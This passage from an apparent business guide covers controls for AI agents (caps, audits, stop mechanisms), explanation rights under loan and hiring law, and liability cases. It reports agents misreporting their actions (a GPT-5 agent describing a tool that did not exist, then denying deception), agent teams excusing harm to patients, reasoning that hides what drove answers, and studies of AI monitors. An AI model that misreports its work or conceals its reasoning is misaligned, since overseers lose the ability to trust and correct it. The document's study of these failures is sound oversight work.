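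A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from committing the company to future costs. The agent that sold the store credit hadn't paid anyone, so a payment cap wouldn't have stopped it. Any action that creates such a commitment needs its own limit, or the agent should have no way to take it.

Accountants have long separated the person who requests a payment from the person who releases it, because stealing then requires two people. The same separation helps with an agent only if the release step uses information the agent can't change. Before releasing a payment, the software can check that the supplier exists, that the bank account matches the one on file and that nobody has already paid the invoice. These checks only compare records, so they work even if the agent has misread every email. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius couldn't make purchases itself and had to go through a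 person each time.

Rules and records should also be stored outside the agent's memory. If the café's stock system had shown Mona its open orders, a limited context window would have mattered less. Shift-planning software could have counted late arrivals and sent a warning after the third, whether or not Luna remembered its policy.

### How a cap limits the loss

Suppose the manufacturer has 10,000 disputes a year, or about 40 each working day, and 85% of them are for less than $5,000. It starts with tighter caps than those in the specimen conditions. The agent may pay up to $5,000 per dispute and $50,000 a day, and somebody reviews its work at the end of each day. The $8,000 dispute over the jars would go to a clerk.

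If every payment the agent makes is wrong, it can make ten of $5,000, or more smaller ones, before the software refuses the rest. The company can therefore lose at most $50,000 before the daily review, whether the agent's error rate is 0.5% or 100%. The company can work out this limit without testing the agent, which is useful because nobody knows the exact error rate.

Both caps are needed to limit losses. With only the limit per payment, 40 bad payments could cost $200,000 in a day, and a fault that repeatedly paid the same invoices could cost far more. The agent could lose the whole $50,000 daily limit on one forged invoice if there were no limit per payment.

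The protection from a $50,000 daily cap also depends on how the company applies it. If five agents each have their own cap, together they can pay out $250,000 in a day. A single agent can pay out the same amount if nobody does the review for a five-day working week. An agent could also get round the limit per payment by splitting a $20,000 claim into four, so the software has to add up all payments on the same invoice. The cap limits only the money paid out. If the agent sends a confidential contract to a competitor, the harm could exceed $50,000.

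With a 48-hour hold, the review can happen before the money leaves. Bad payments in one day's queue can total at most $50,000, and the company can still cancel any it finds.

### Why a second AI is not an independent check

Having another agent do the daily review would be cheaper. Anthropic tried something similar in Project Vend when it gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Neither agent objected to the onion contract. Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

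*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents' reviews of each other more systematically. It compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the results showed whether the agents gave up safety or savings.

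When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With Claude Opus 4.7 the gap was 36 points. Srinivasan and colleagues then had agents review each other's work before accepting it, using separate reviewers, programmers who checked each other, or the manager. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system.

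The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did. When they found that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore this, excuse it or treat it as another agent's job. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker in a second task, recommending news articles.

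In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, and one agent, the safety lead, became responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. Averaged across five models, the two changes together raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. Appointing the safety lead alone added 26 points, and the document alone added 15.

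These teams had to choose between conflicting goals, not spot wrong payments, so the results don't show what share of payment errors a checking agent would miss. The study also covered only Claude models. Still, the results give a company good reason to test a second agent before relying on it to catch errors. The company can plant errors like those the first agent makes and see how many the second one catches. If the first agent is wrong in 0.5% of cases and the second catches 30% of those errors, 0.35% of cases will still be wrong.

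Good business results don't show that an AI system is following safety and ethical aims. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents across 12 tasks, but followed safety and ethical aims less well. A manager who looked only at sales or costs would prefer the team and miss this problem.

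Using a model from a different developer may help, although models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Checking a different source of information usually helps more. If a supplier forges a delivery note, two agents that read it may both accept it, but the warehouse's stock count will show that the goods never arrived.

AI monitors are still useful as alarms. Andon Labs uses agents to read its vending agents' messages in real time and report obvious misbehaviour. To save money, the lab shows them only a short stretch of messages at a time, and they often can't tell whether an agent is telling the truth. The lab therefore also has a reasoning model search much longer logs afterwards. At Andon Market, a monitor compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff to violations, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem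 at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The lateness still continued for months, perhaps because the attendance rule was Luna's own rather than part of those instructions.

### Audits, alarms and incident logs

The daily review can cover a random sample of payments. The monitoring budget in the earlier example was $2 per case, or $20,000 a year, which is enough for about four $20 audits each working day. If an auditor checks four random payments and recognises every error among them, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, where p is the agent's error rate. The table assumes the agent pays out the full $50,000 every day.

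| Agent's error rate | Average working days until an audit finds an error | Average loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $50,000 |
| 20% | 1.7 | $16,900 |
| 5% | 5.4 | $13,500 |
| 0.5% | 50 | $12,600 |

The cap and the audits therefore work well together. The auditor quickly finds faults that cost a lot each day, and the faults that take weeks to find cost little each day. If the auditor recognises only half the errors, the losses in the bottom two rows roughly double. The auditor should work from the original documents, and a computer should choose the payments to audit, because people tend to pick cases that already look odd. The company can audit large payments more often if it reports those results separately.

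Some outcomes arrive too late for an audit to help much, such as a loan default after three years. Drift alarms instead track changes in the incoming cases. The manufacturer normally sends about 15% of its 200 weekly disputes to clerks, or 30 a week. Chance alone would rarely push this above 45, so the manufacturer could set an alarm at that number. It could also track the share of disputes from new suppliers and the number just below $5,000, in case suppliers have discovered the cap. An alarm means somebody should check whether the old test results still apply, though the agent may not be making more errors.

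When something goes wrong, the company should record what happened, how much it cost, how somebody found out and which version of the agent was running. It should also record how many cases of each kind the agent handled. Three wrong payments among 8,000 to established suppliers is an error rate of about 0.04%, while three among 300 to new suppliers is 1%. Without the case counts, the two groups would look equally risky, and a manager might respond to the more embarrassing incident instead of the kind with the higher error rate.

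The log should include failures that another control stopped. One of Andon Labs' agents believed a customer who claimed to have $1 million to spend on algorithms and drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about buying some. A human reviewer stopped the email, so it did no harm, but the same agent might believe a fraudulent supplier next time.

The records should come from the payment software, not from the agent's own description of what it did. When a founder of Andon Labs asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it used Amazon, the agent gave the name and inputs of a tool for filling a shopping cart, but no such tool existed. When challenged, the agent at first denied any deception.

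### Retesting after a change

The specimen conditions end the invoice agent's approval whenever anyone changes its model, instructions, tools or permissions, because such a change can alter how the agent behaves. Mona, the café's agent, first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and spent about $38,000 against revenue of $9,000, according to an Israeli news report, ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. After Andon Labs switched it to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it began to cut orders. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that part of the early spending was on setting up the café, so the figures aren't a fair comparison between the models. Still, anyone who had learned from the first months how much Mona tended to order would have had to learn it again after the switch.

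A new model may also fail to fix an old fault. In July 2026, Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Fable 5, recorded "no issue" when an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late.

A model's general ability also doesn't show whether it will be safe in a particular set-up. In the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest safety gap of any model in the sepsis task but the smallest, about three points, in the news task. A good result for a single agent also did little to predict how a team of the same agents would behave. A manufacturer that replaces one invoice agent with a team of three should therefore treat the team as a new system.

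The retest can start with the old disputes and planted errors from earlier trials, along with every incident in the log. If possible, the company should change one thing at a time. Project Vend improved after Anthropic had changed almost everything, so it is hard for others to know which changes to copy. After a retest, the agent can return under a lower daily cap for a few weeks, as in a staged rollout.

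### When to take authority back

Luna had a written attendance policy but didn't apply it, and a company can be just as lenient with its agent. As with the test conditions, the company should set the thresholds for withdrawing authority in advance and have software apply as many of them as possible.

| Trigger | Immediate result | Before the agent gets its authority back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a prohibited action | The payment software blocks all its payments | The team finds the cause and repeats the safety tests |
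| Auditors find three wrong payments in a batch of 100 | The agent only recommends, and clerks decide | It meets the original error limit on new cases |
| A drift alarm goes off | The daily cap falls by half | An auditor explains the change |
| Somebody changes the model, prompt or tools | The agent only recommends | It passes the retest |
| Nobody completes the daily review | The agent can't pay anything the next day | Somebody completes the review |

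The second threshold, three errors in a batch, is a compromise. An agent that is wrong in 0.5% of cases, the most the specimen conditions allow, would reach it in about 1.4% of batches, while an agent that is wrong in 5% of cases would reach it in 88%. A threshold of two errors would catch bad agents sooner, but it would also suspend an acceptable one in about 9% of batches. At four audits a day, a batch takes five weeks, which is another reason to have a cap.

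Any clerk who works with the agent should also be able to stop it, without asking permission, when they see a problem that no threshold covers. If the clerk is wrong and the agent stays off for a day, clerks have to handle about 34 extra disputes at $20 each, or $680. If the clerk is right, stopping the agent may save up to $50,000. At the full $50,000, stopping it is worthwhile even if the chance of such a fault is only 1.4%. Restarting the agent should require more authority than stopping it, so that the person who wants the savings can't simply switch it back on.

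The stop has to work in the payment software, for example by cancelling the agent's login. A message asking the agent to stop depends on the agent obeying, and Lemkin's experience shows why that isn't enough. The stop should also block payments in the 48-hour hold. The team should practise using the stop and time how long it takes.

None of this works if the company can't manage without the agent. Suppose it keeps only enough clerks for the six disputes a day that the agent passes on. When it suspends the agent, 34 disputes a day go unanswered, and the backlog reaches 170 after a working week. Managers would be under heavy pressure to restart the agent before anyone had found the fault. The company needs clerks in other jobs who can return for a few weeks, and it can keep them in practice by giving them the random 5% of cases that people still decide. It can also save the clerks some time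 by keeping the agent running as an adviser, but they should watch for the fault that led to the suspension.

### Whether tight limits remove the benefit

One objection is that an agent with so many limits isn't worth having. *Project Vend* raises a version of this objection at the end, warning that guardrails could be restrictive enough to hold back a model's economic potential. Some limits do have this effect. If a person has to approve every action, for example, the company pays for both the agent and the person.

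A cap removes the benefit if too few cases fall below it. The manufacturer saves $18 on each dispute the agent settles, but monitoring adds $2 to the cost of each one the agent passes to a clerk.

| Limit per dispute | Share the agent settles | Yearly saving on 10,000 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $180,000 |
| $5,000 | 85% | $150,000 |
| $500 | 30% | $40,000 |
| $50 | 5% | −$10,000 |

The shares for $500 and $50 are illustrative. The $5,000 limit costs the company $30,000 a year in lost savings, a sixth of the total, and keeps the agent from handling the largest disputes. The $50 limit removes the benefit, because the agent has to settle at least 10% of disputes to pay for its monitoring. The daily cap costs little if the agent's 34 payments a day average less than about $1,470. On busier days, some disputes would wait until the next morning or go to a clerk.

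In many businesses, most cases are small and most of the money is in a few large ones, so a cap on the size of the cases an AI system can decide alone can remove much of the risk while keeping most of the savings from automation. A cap works less well when all the cases are large. A company that makes 30 property purchases a year would save very little by automating the cheapest five.

Other limits have almost no downside. The invoice agent does its job just as well without access to payroll, and comparing bank account numbers takes a fraction of a second. A 48-hour hold is a problem only when a payment is urgent, and the company can send urgent payments to a clerk.

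The company can also raise a cap when the evidence supports it. Suppose another 1,000 disputes a year are for $5,000 to $20,000 and average $10,000. Letting the agent settle them would save $20 each, or $20,000 a year. If each error costs $10,000, this is worthwhile only if the agent's error rate on these disputes is at most 0.2 percentage points above the clerks'. If the clerks are wrong in 0.4% of them, the agent must stay below 0.6%, and by the rule of three it would need about 500 correct decisions in a row to show this. It could build that record in about six months by deciding these disputes in a shadow trial while clerks continue to make the payments.

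## Giving reasons and answering for errors

Even under a tight cap, an AI system will sometimes refuse the wrong person or pay the wrong amount. Whoever bears the loss may want a reason, a correction or compensation. To provide any of these, a company needs to know what its system did, and someone has to be responsible for the error.

### Three things people call an explanation

Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman a $20,000 loan because somebody typed her income as $28,000 instead of $82,000. Three things could count as an explanation for the refusal.

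An audit record shows what happened. It includes the application as the software received it, the source of each figure, the model version, the score, the pass mark and the name of anyone who reviewed the case. A contestable reason is one the applicant can check and dispute, such as "your debt payments are too high for an income of $28,000", which she can answer with a payslip. A mechanistic account describes how the model turned her application into a score.

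A company can have one of these without the others. A mechanistic account wouldn't reveal the typing error, because the model processed an income of $28,000 exactly as its designers intended. The audit record contains the wrong figure, but the applicant may never see that record. If the lender tells her only that her income is insufficient, she has no reason to suspect a mistake.

Nobody can check a reason without a record. For an AI agent, the record has to include the output itself, since running the agent again may give a different answer. For each invoice, the food manufacturer should save:

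- the documents the agent read, as they were at the time;
- the model version, instructions and permissions;
- every tool the agent used and what it returned;
- the agent's answer, and any rule the payment software then applied to it;
- the name of any reviewer, what they changed and how long they took;
- what eventually happened, such as a complaint or a refund.

### Turning a score into a reason

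Even when everyone can see how a model works, someone has to choose which reasons to give. Suppose the lender uses a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 60.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who only just pass | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments, at 48% of income | 10 | 22 | 35 |
| Payment history, with two late payments | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Time in current job, at eight months | 12 | 13 | 20 |
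| Total | 52 | 60 | 100 |

The applicant's debt payments are the main reason by either method, since they lose her 12 points compared with applicants who only just pass and 25 compared with the maximum. Her payment history is her second-largest loss compared with the maximum, but it is better than the average among applicants who only just pass. The lender should choose its method in advance, or its staff could pick whichever reason is easiest to defend.

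The lender can also tell her what would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. If debt payments at 35% of income earn 20 points, payments at that level would have given her a passing score of 62. This gives her a target, and it may prompt her to notice that the 48% figure is wrong, because her debt payments are only 16% of her real income.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

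Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that companies should start with models people can understand. A black box is a model whose workings are secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. Companies often explain one by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin pointed out that if the imitation always matched the original, the company could just use the imitation. If the imitation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell which group her case is in.

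Rudin also argued that companies don't usually have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. When the data consist of meaningful columns such as income and age, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her example was a short list of rules that used only age, sex and the number of past offences to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the system with 137 inputs. A long list of inputs also gives staff more chances to make a typing error that nobody notices.

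Cynthia Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

The philosopher Alex John London replied to this kind of argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). For decades, doctors prescribed aspirin because patients got better, though no one knew how it worked. London argued that proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation, and that plausible theories about how treatments work have often misled doctors.

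The two positions conflict mainly when the black box is more accurate. Suppose a black box wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 applicants and a scorecard wrongly refuses 120. If the scorecard's reasons allow a quarter of those 120 people to correct a mistake in time, only 90 wrong refusals remain, and the scorecard does better. If hardly anyone appeals, the black box does better. A lender could find out which is better in its own case by testing the whole process, including appeals, but not by comparing the models alone. Rudin's weaker proposal is easy to carry out for loan scoring, because building a simple model for comparison takes little time.

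Her argument is harder to apply to an invoice agent, because a simple scorecard can't process two weeks of emails. But the company can use a language model to extract the facts, such as how many cases each delivery note lists, and a written rule to determine the payment. A clerk can then check each fact against its source document. This works less well for disputes over an ambiguous promise in an email, because interpreting the promise is most of the decision.

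### Whether a language model's reasons are the real ones

A language model can explain any decision fluently, but the explanation may leave out what changed its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so a company can't assume that a more detailed explanation is more honest.

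An experiment on hiring is closer to business use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs along with realistic details about the employer. The share of candidates the models would interview differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or gender, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning discussed skills and experience and showed no sign that race or gender had played a part.

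More encouragingly, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models struggle to hide their aims when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. An auditor may therefore learn a good deal from an agent's notes on a complicated fraud. But a model can reject a CV without writing out its reasoning, so its notes on that decision are weaker evidence.

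These studies used older models, and the rates will differ for an invoice agent in 2026. A company can test its own agent by changing one fact and running the case again. If an agent says it rejected an applicant for lack of experience, testers can add three years of experience to one copy of the CV and change only the name in another. If the added experience makes no difference and the name does, the stated reason was wrong. They should run each version many times to rule out chance. The company should then base the reasons it gives applicants on facts that passed such a test, instead of copying the agent's text.

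### Refusing a loan

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it has to send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The regulation has no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't find out why its model refused someone can't comply. The lender also has to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months.

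In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

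The EU's Court of Justice extended this rule in the SCHUFA case (2023). A lender had refused a woman credit after getting a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, she might not have been able to get a useful explanation from either company, because the agency hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how the agency had reached the score. A company therefore probably can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve whatever the score suggests.

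In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court said the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, as in the scorecard example. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

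Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, described a European Commission proposal to stop treating such decisions as prohibited outside limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft by member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks will start once the European Parliament agrees its own position. Until the Parliament and the member states agree on new wording, the existing article applies.

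### Rejecting a job applicant

Article 22 also applies when software rejects a job applicant without human involvement. If a recruiter makes the final choice but relies heavily on an AI ranking, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the ranking itself may count as a decision, although that case concerned only credit scores.

American applicants have less right to a reason, because no general federal law requires employers to explain a rejection. An employer that uses a background report from an outside agency has to give the applicant a copy before rejecting her because of it, so that she can correct mistakes. An employer that scores CVs with its own software usually has no such duty, although discrimination law still applies.

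California's privacy regulator went further in 2025, issuing rules on automated decision technology. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using it, explain on request how it worked in each person's case, and let people opt out unless an exception applies. For example, a company generally doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision.

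These rules apply only when the technology fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves 300 items a day would probably not qualify. Many loan decisions fall outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law. Separate state rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years.

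### The delayed European duties

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or select job applicants as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, test accuracy, and design the systems to keep logs and allow human oversight. Companies that use them will have to assign competent people to oversee them, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants about the system. Lenders will also have to assess the system's effects on people's rights before first using it.

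These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for lending and hiring systems. A system already in use by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline. A company could therefore avoid the duties for a while by launching early, but an agent may soon lose its exemption if its developer keeps redesigning it.

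The Act also includes a right to an explanation, which lets a person ask for the main elements of a decision and the AI's role in it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a person makes using the AI's output. The right has no practical effect yet. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), held when the delay was still a proposal, explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

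Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes draft guidelines under which adding a human reviewer won't take a system out of the high-risk class. The guidelines were not final in late November 2026.

| Rule | Refused loan | Rejected job applicant | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest most fully automated refusals | The same | In force; changes under discussion |
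| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Covers individuals' creditworthiness | Covers recruitment and selection | Start on December 2, 2027 |
| US adverse-action rules | Specific main reasons | A copy of any outside background report | In force |
| California's automated decision rules | Many lenders' data exempt | Notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or an exception | Existing users must comply by January 1, 2027 |

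### The gap in US bank guidance

On April 17, 2026, the three main banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, the federal guidance on managing models that American banks had followed since 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announces the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

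The new guidance still covers ordinary credit-scoring models and other AI that is neither generative nor agentic, but it is looser than the old text. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks no longer have to review each model at least once a year. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

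Banks still need controls on agents despite the omission. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, points out that the excluded systems still fall under a bank's general risk management, and that regulators can act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Lending law also hasn't changed. If an agent reads an applicant's bank statements and passes an income figure to a scoring model, the guidance covers the model but not the agent. The bank still has to give the applicant accurate reasons for its decision, even if the agent misread the statements. It is therefore sensible for the bank to test the whole chain to the standard it already uses for the model.

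In April the OCC said that the regulators planned to ask banks and the public for information about AI, including agents, "in the near future". Before settling its policy, a bank should check whether the regulators have published that request.

### An airline's chatbot and a vendor's hiring software

A company is usually responsible for what its AI system tells customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website said customers couldn't claim it after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

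In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal hears small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but it relied on the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether a person or a program wrote it.

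Responsibility is less clear when a vendor's software helps hundreds of employers choose staff. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells such software. He says companies using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that it discriminates by race, age and disability. *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech* (Duffy, 2025) describes an application Mobley sent at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected by 1:50 a.m. The timing suggests no recruiter read it, but a simple rule set by the employer could have rejected him as quickly as an AI system.

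Workday says employers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent, Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The remaining claims include disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever its purpose.

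In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join an age claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to certify much larger classes (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age group. The hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

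Much of the dispute concerns missing records. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. The data it gave the applicants' lawyers doesn't include ages. Workday also says that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison is weak because most job applications fail at any employer. A better one would compare rejection rates for similar applicants, which requires a record of when each feature was on and whom it scored. An employer that buys such software should keep this record itself, since it may need it to defend its choices or to blame the vendor.

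### What insurance pays for

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for the industry, has written standard exclusions for generative AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add these to general liability policies, which cover claims such as injury, property damage and defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and directors' decisions.

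An exclusion matters only if the policy would otherwise have paid. General liability insurance wouldn't normally cover a wrong supplier payment anyway, because nobody was injured and nothing was damaged. A discrimination claim usually falls under a separate employment policy. The company should therefore ask its broker which policy would pay for each of its three or four most likely AI errors.

Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI system does worse than expected, as it might if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The buyer still bears the cost of the expected errors. Suppose an invoice agent is expected to be wrong in 0.5% of 10,000 cases but is wrong in 1.5%, and each error costs $8,000. A policy that covered only the excess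 errors would pay $800,000 and leave the company with $400,000 in losses.

American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Since hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, the percentage is a poor guide to how likely a given company is to face a claim. A company may learn more from an insurer's questions than from such figures. If no insurer will quote a price after seeing the system's test results, the company should find out why before it lets the system make the decision.

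### Whether someone who pays or answers is enough

Liability for errors does not by itself make automation acceptable, because most people who suffer an error never claim. A company that had to pay for every harm it caused would count other people's losses as its own and automate only when doing so reduced the total. In the earlier lending example, a wrong refusal costs the lender $2,000 and the borrower $30,000, and if the borrower never claims, the lender bears only the $2,000.

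| Share of wrongly refused borrowers who receive full compensation | Lender's average cost per error | Highest AI error rate the lender would accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | 1.3% |
| 5% | $3,500 | 0.91% |
| 50% | $17,000 | 0.51% |
| All | $32,000 | 0.46% |

At 5%, the lender would accept an error rate twice as high as it should. Giving reasons helps, because people can't claim for an error they don't know about. *Enlightenment 4.0*, a business manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, says that people often need an explanation before they can seek compensation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. If the lender's letter gives only vague reasons, the lender stays in the upper half of the table.

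Money also can't repair some harms. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, many because faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing. Some went to prison. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. The government has paid more than £1 billion in compensation, but that can't restore the time people spent in prison or the lives lost. Horizon wasn't AI, and prosecutors chose to bring the cases, but with AI too, a promise to compensate people is a poor reason to automate a decision that could ruin them.

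Naming an accountable person has a different weakness, which is that the person may have little control over the system. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, although federal investigators also blamed its poor safety practices. Uber's software hadn't been designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. The driver could have braked, but she had no say over the software. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" (2019), because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

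The finance director who signs the manufacturer's test conditions could end up in the same position. To answer for the invoice agent, she needs to be able to read its records, refuse to launch it, stop it without asking permission, and pay for repairs or extra clerks. She also needs to know when the vendor changes the model. If the contract allows changes without notice, she can't be sure that the agent paying suppliers is the one she approved.
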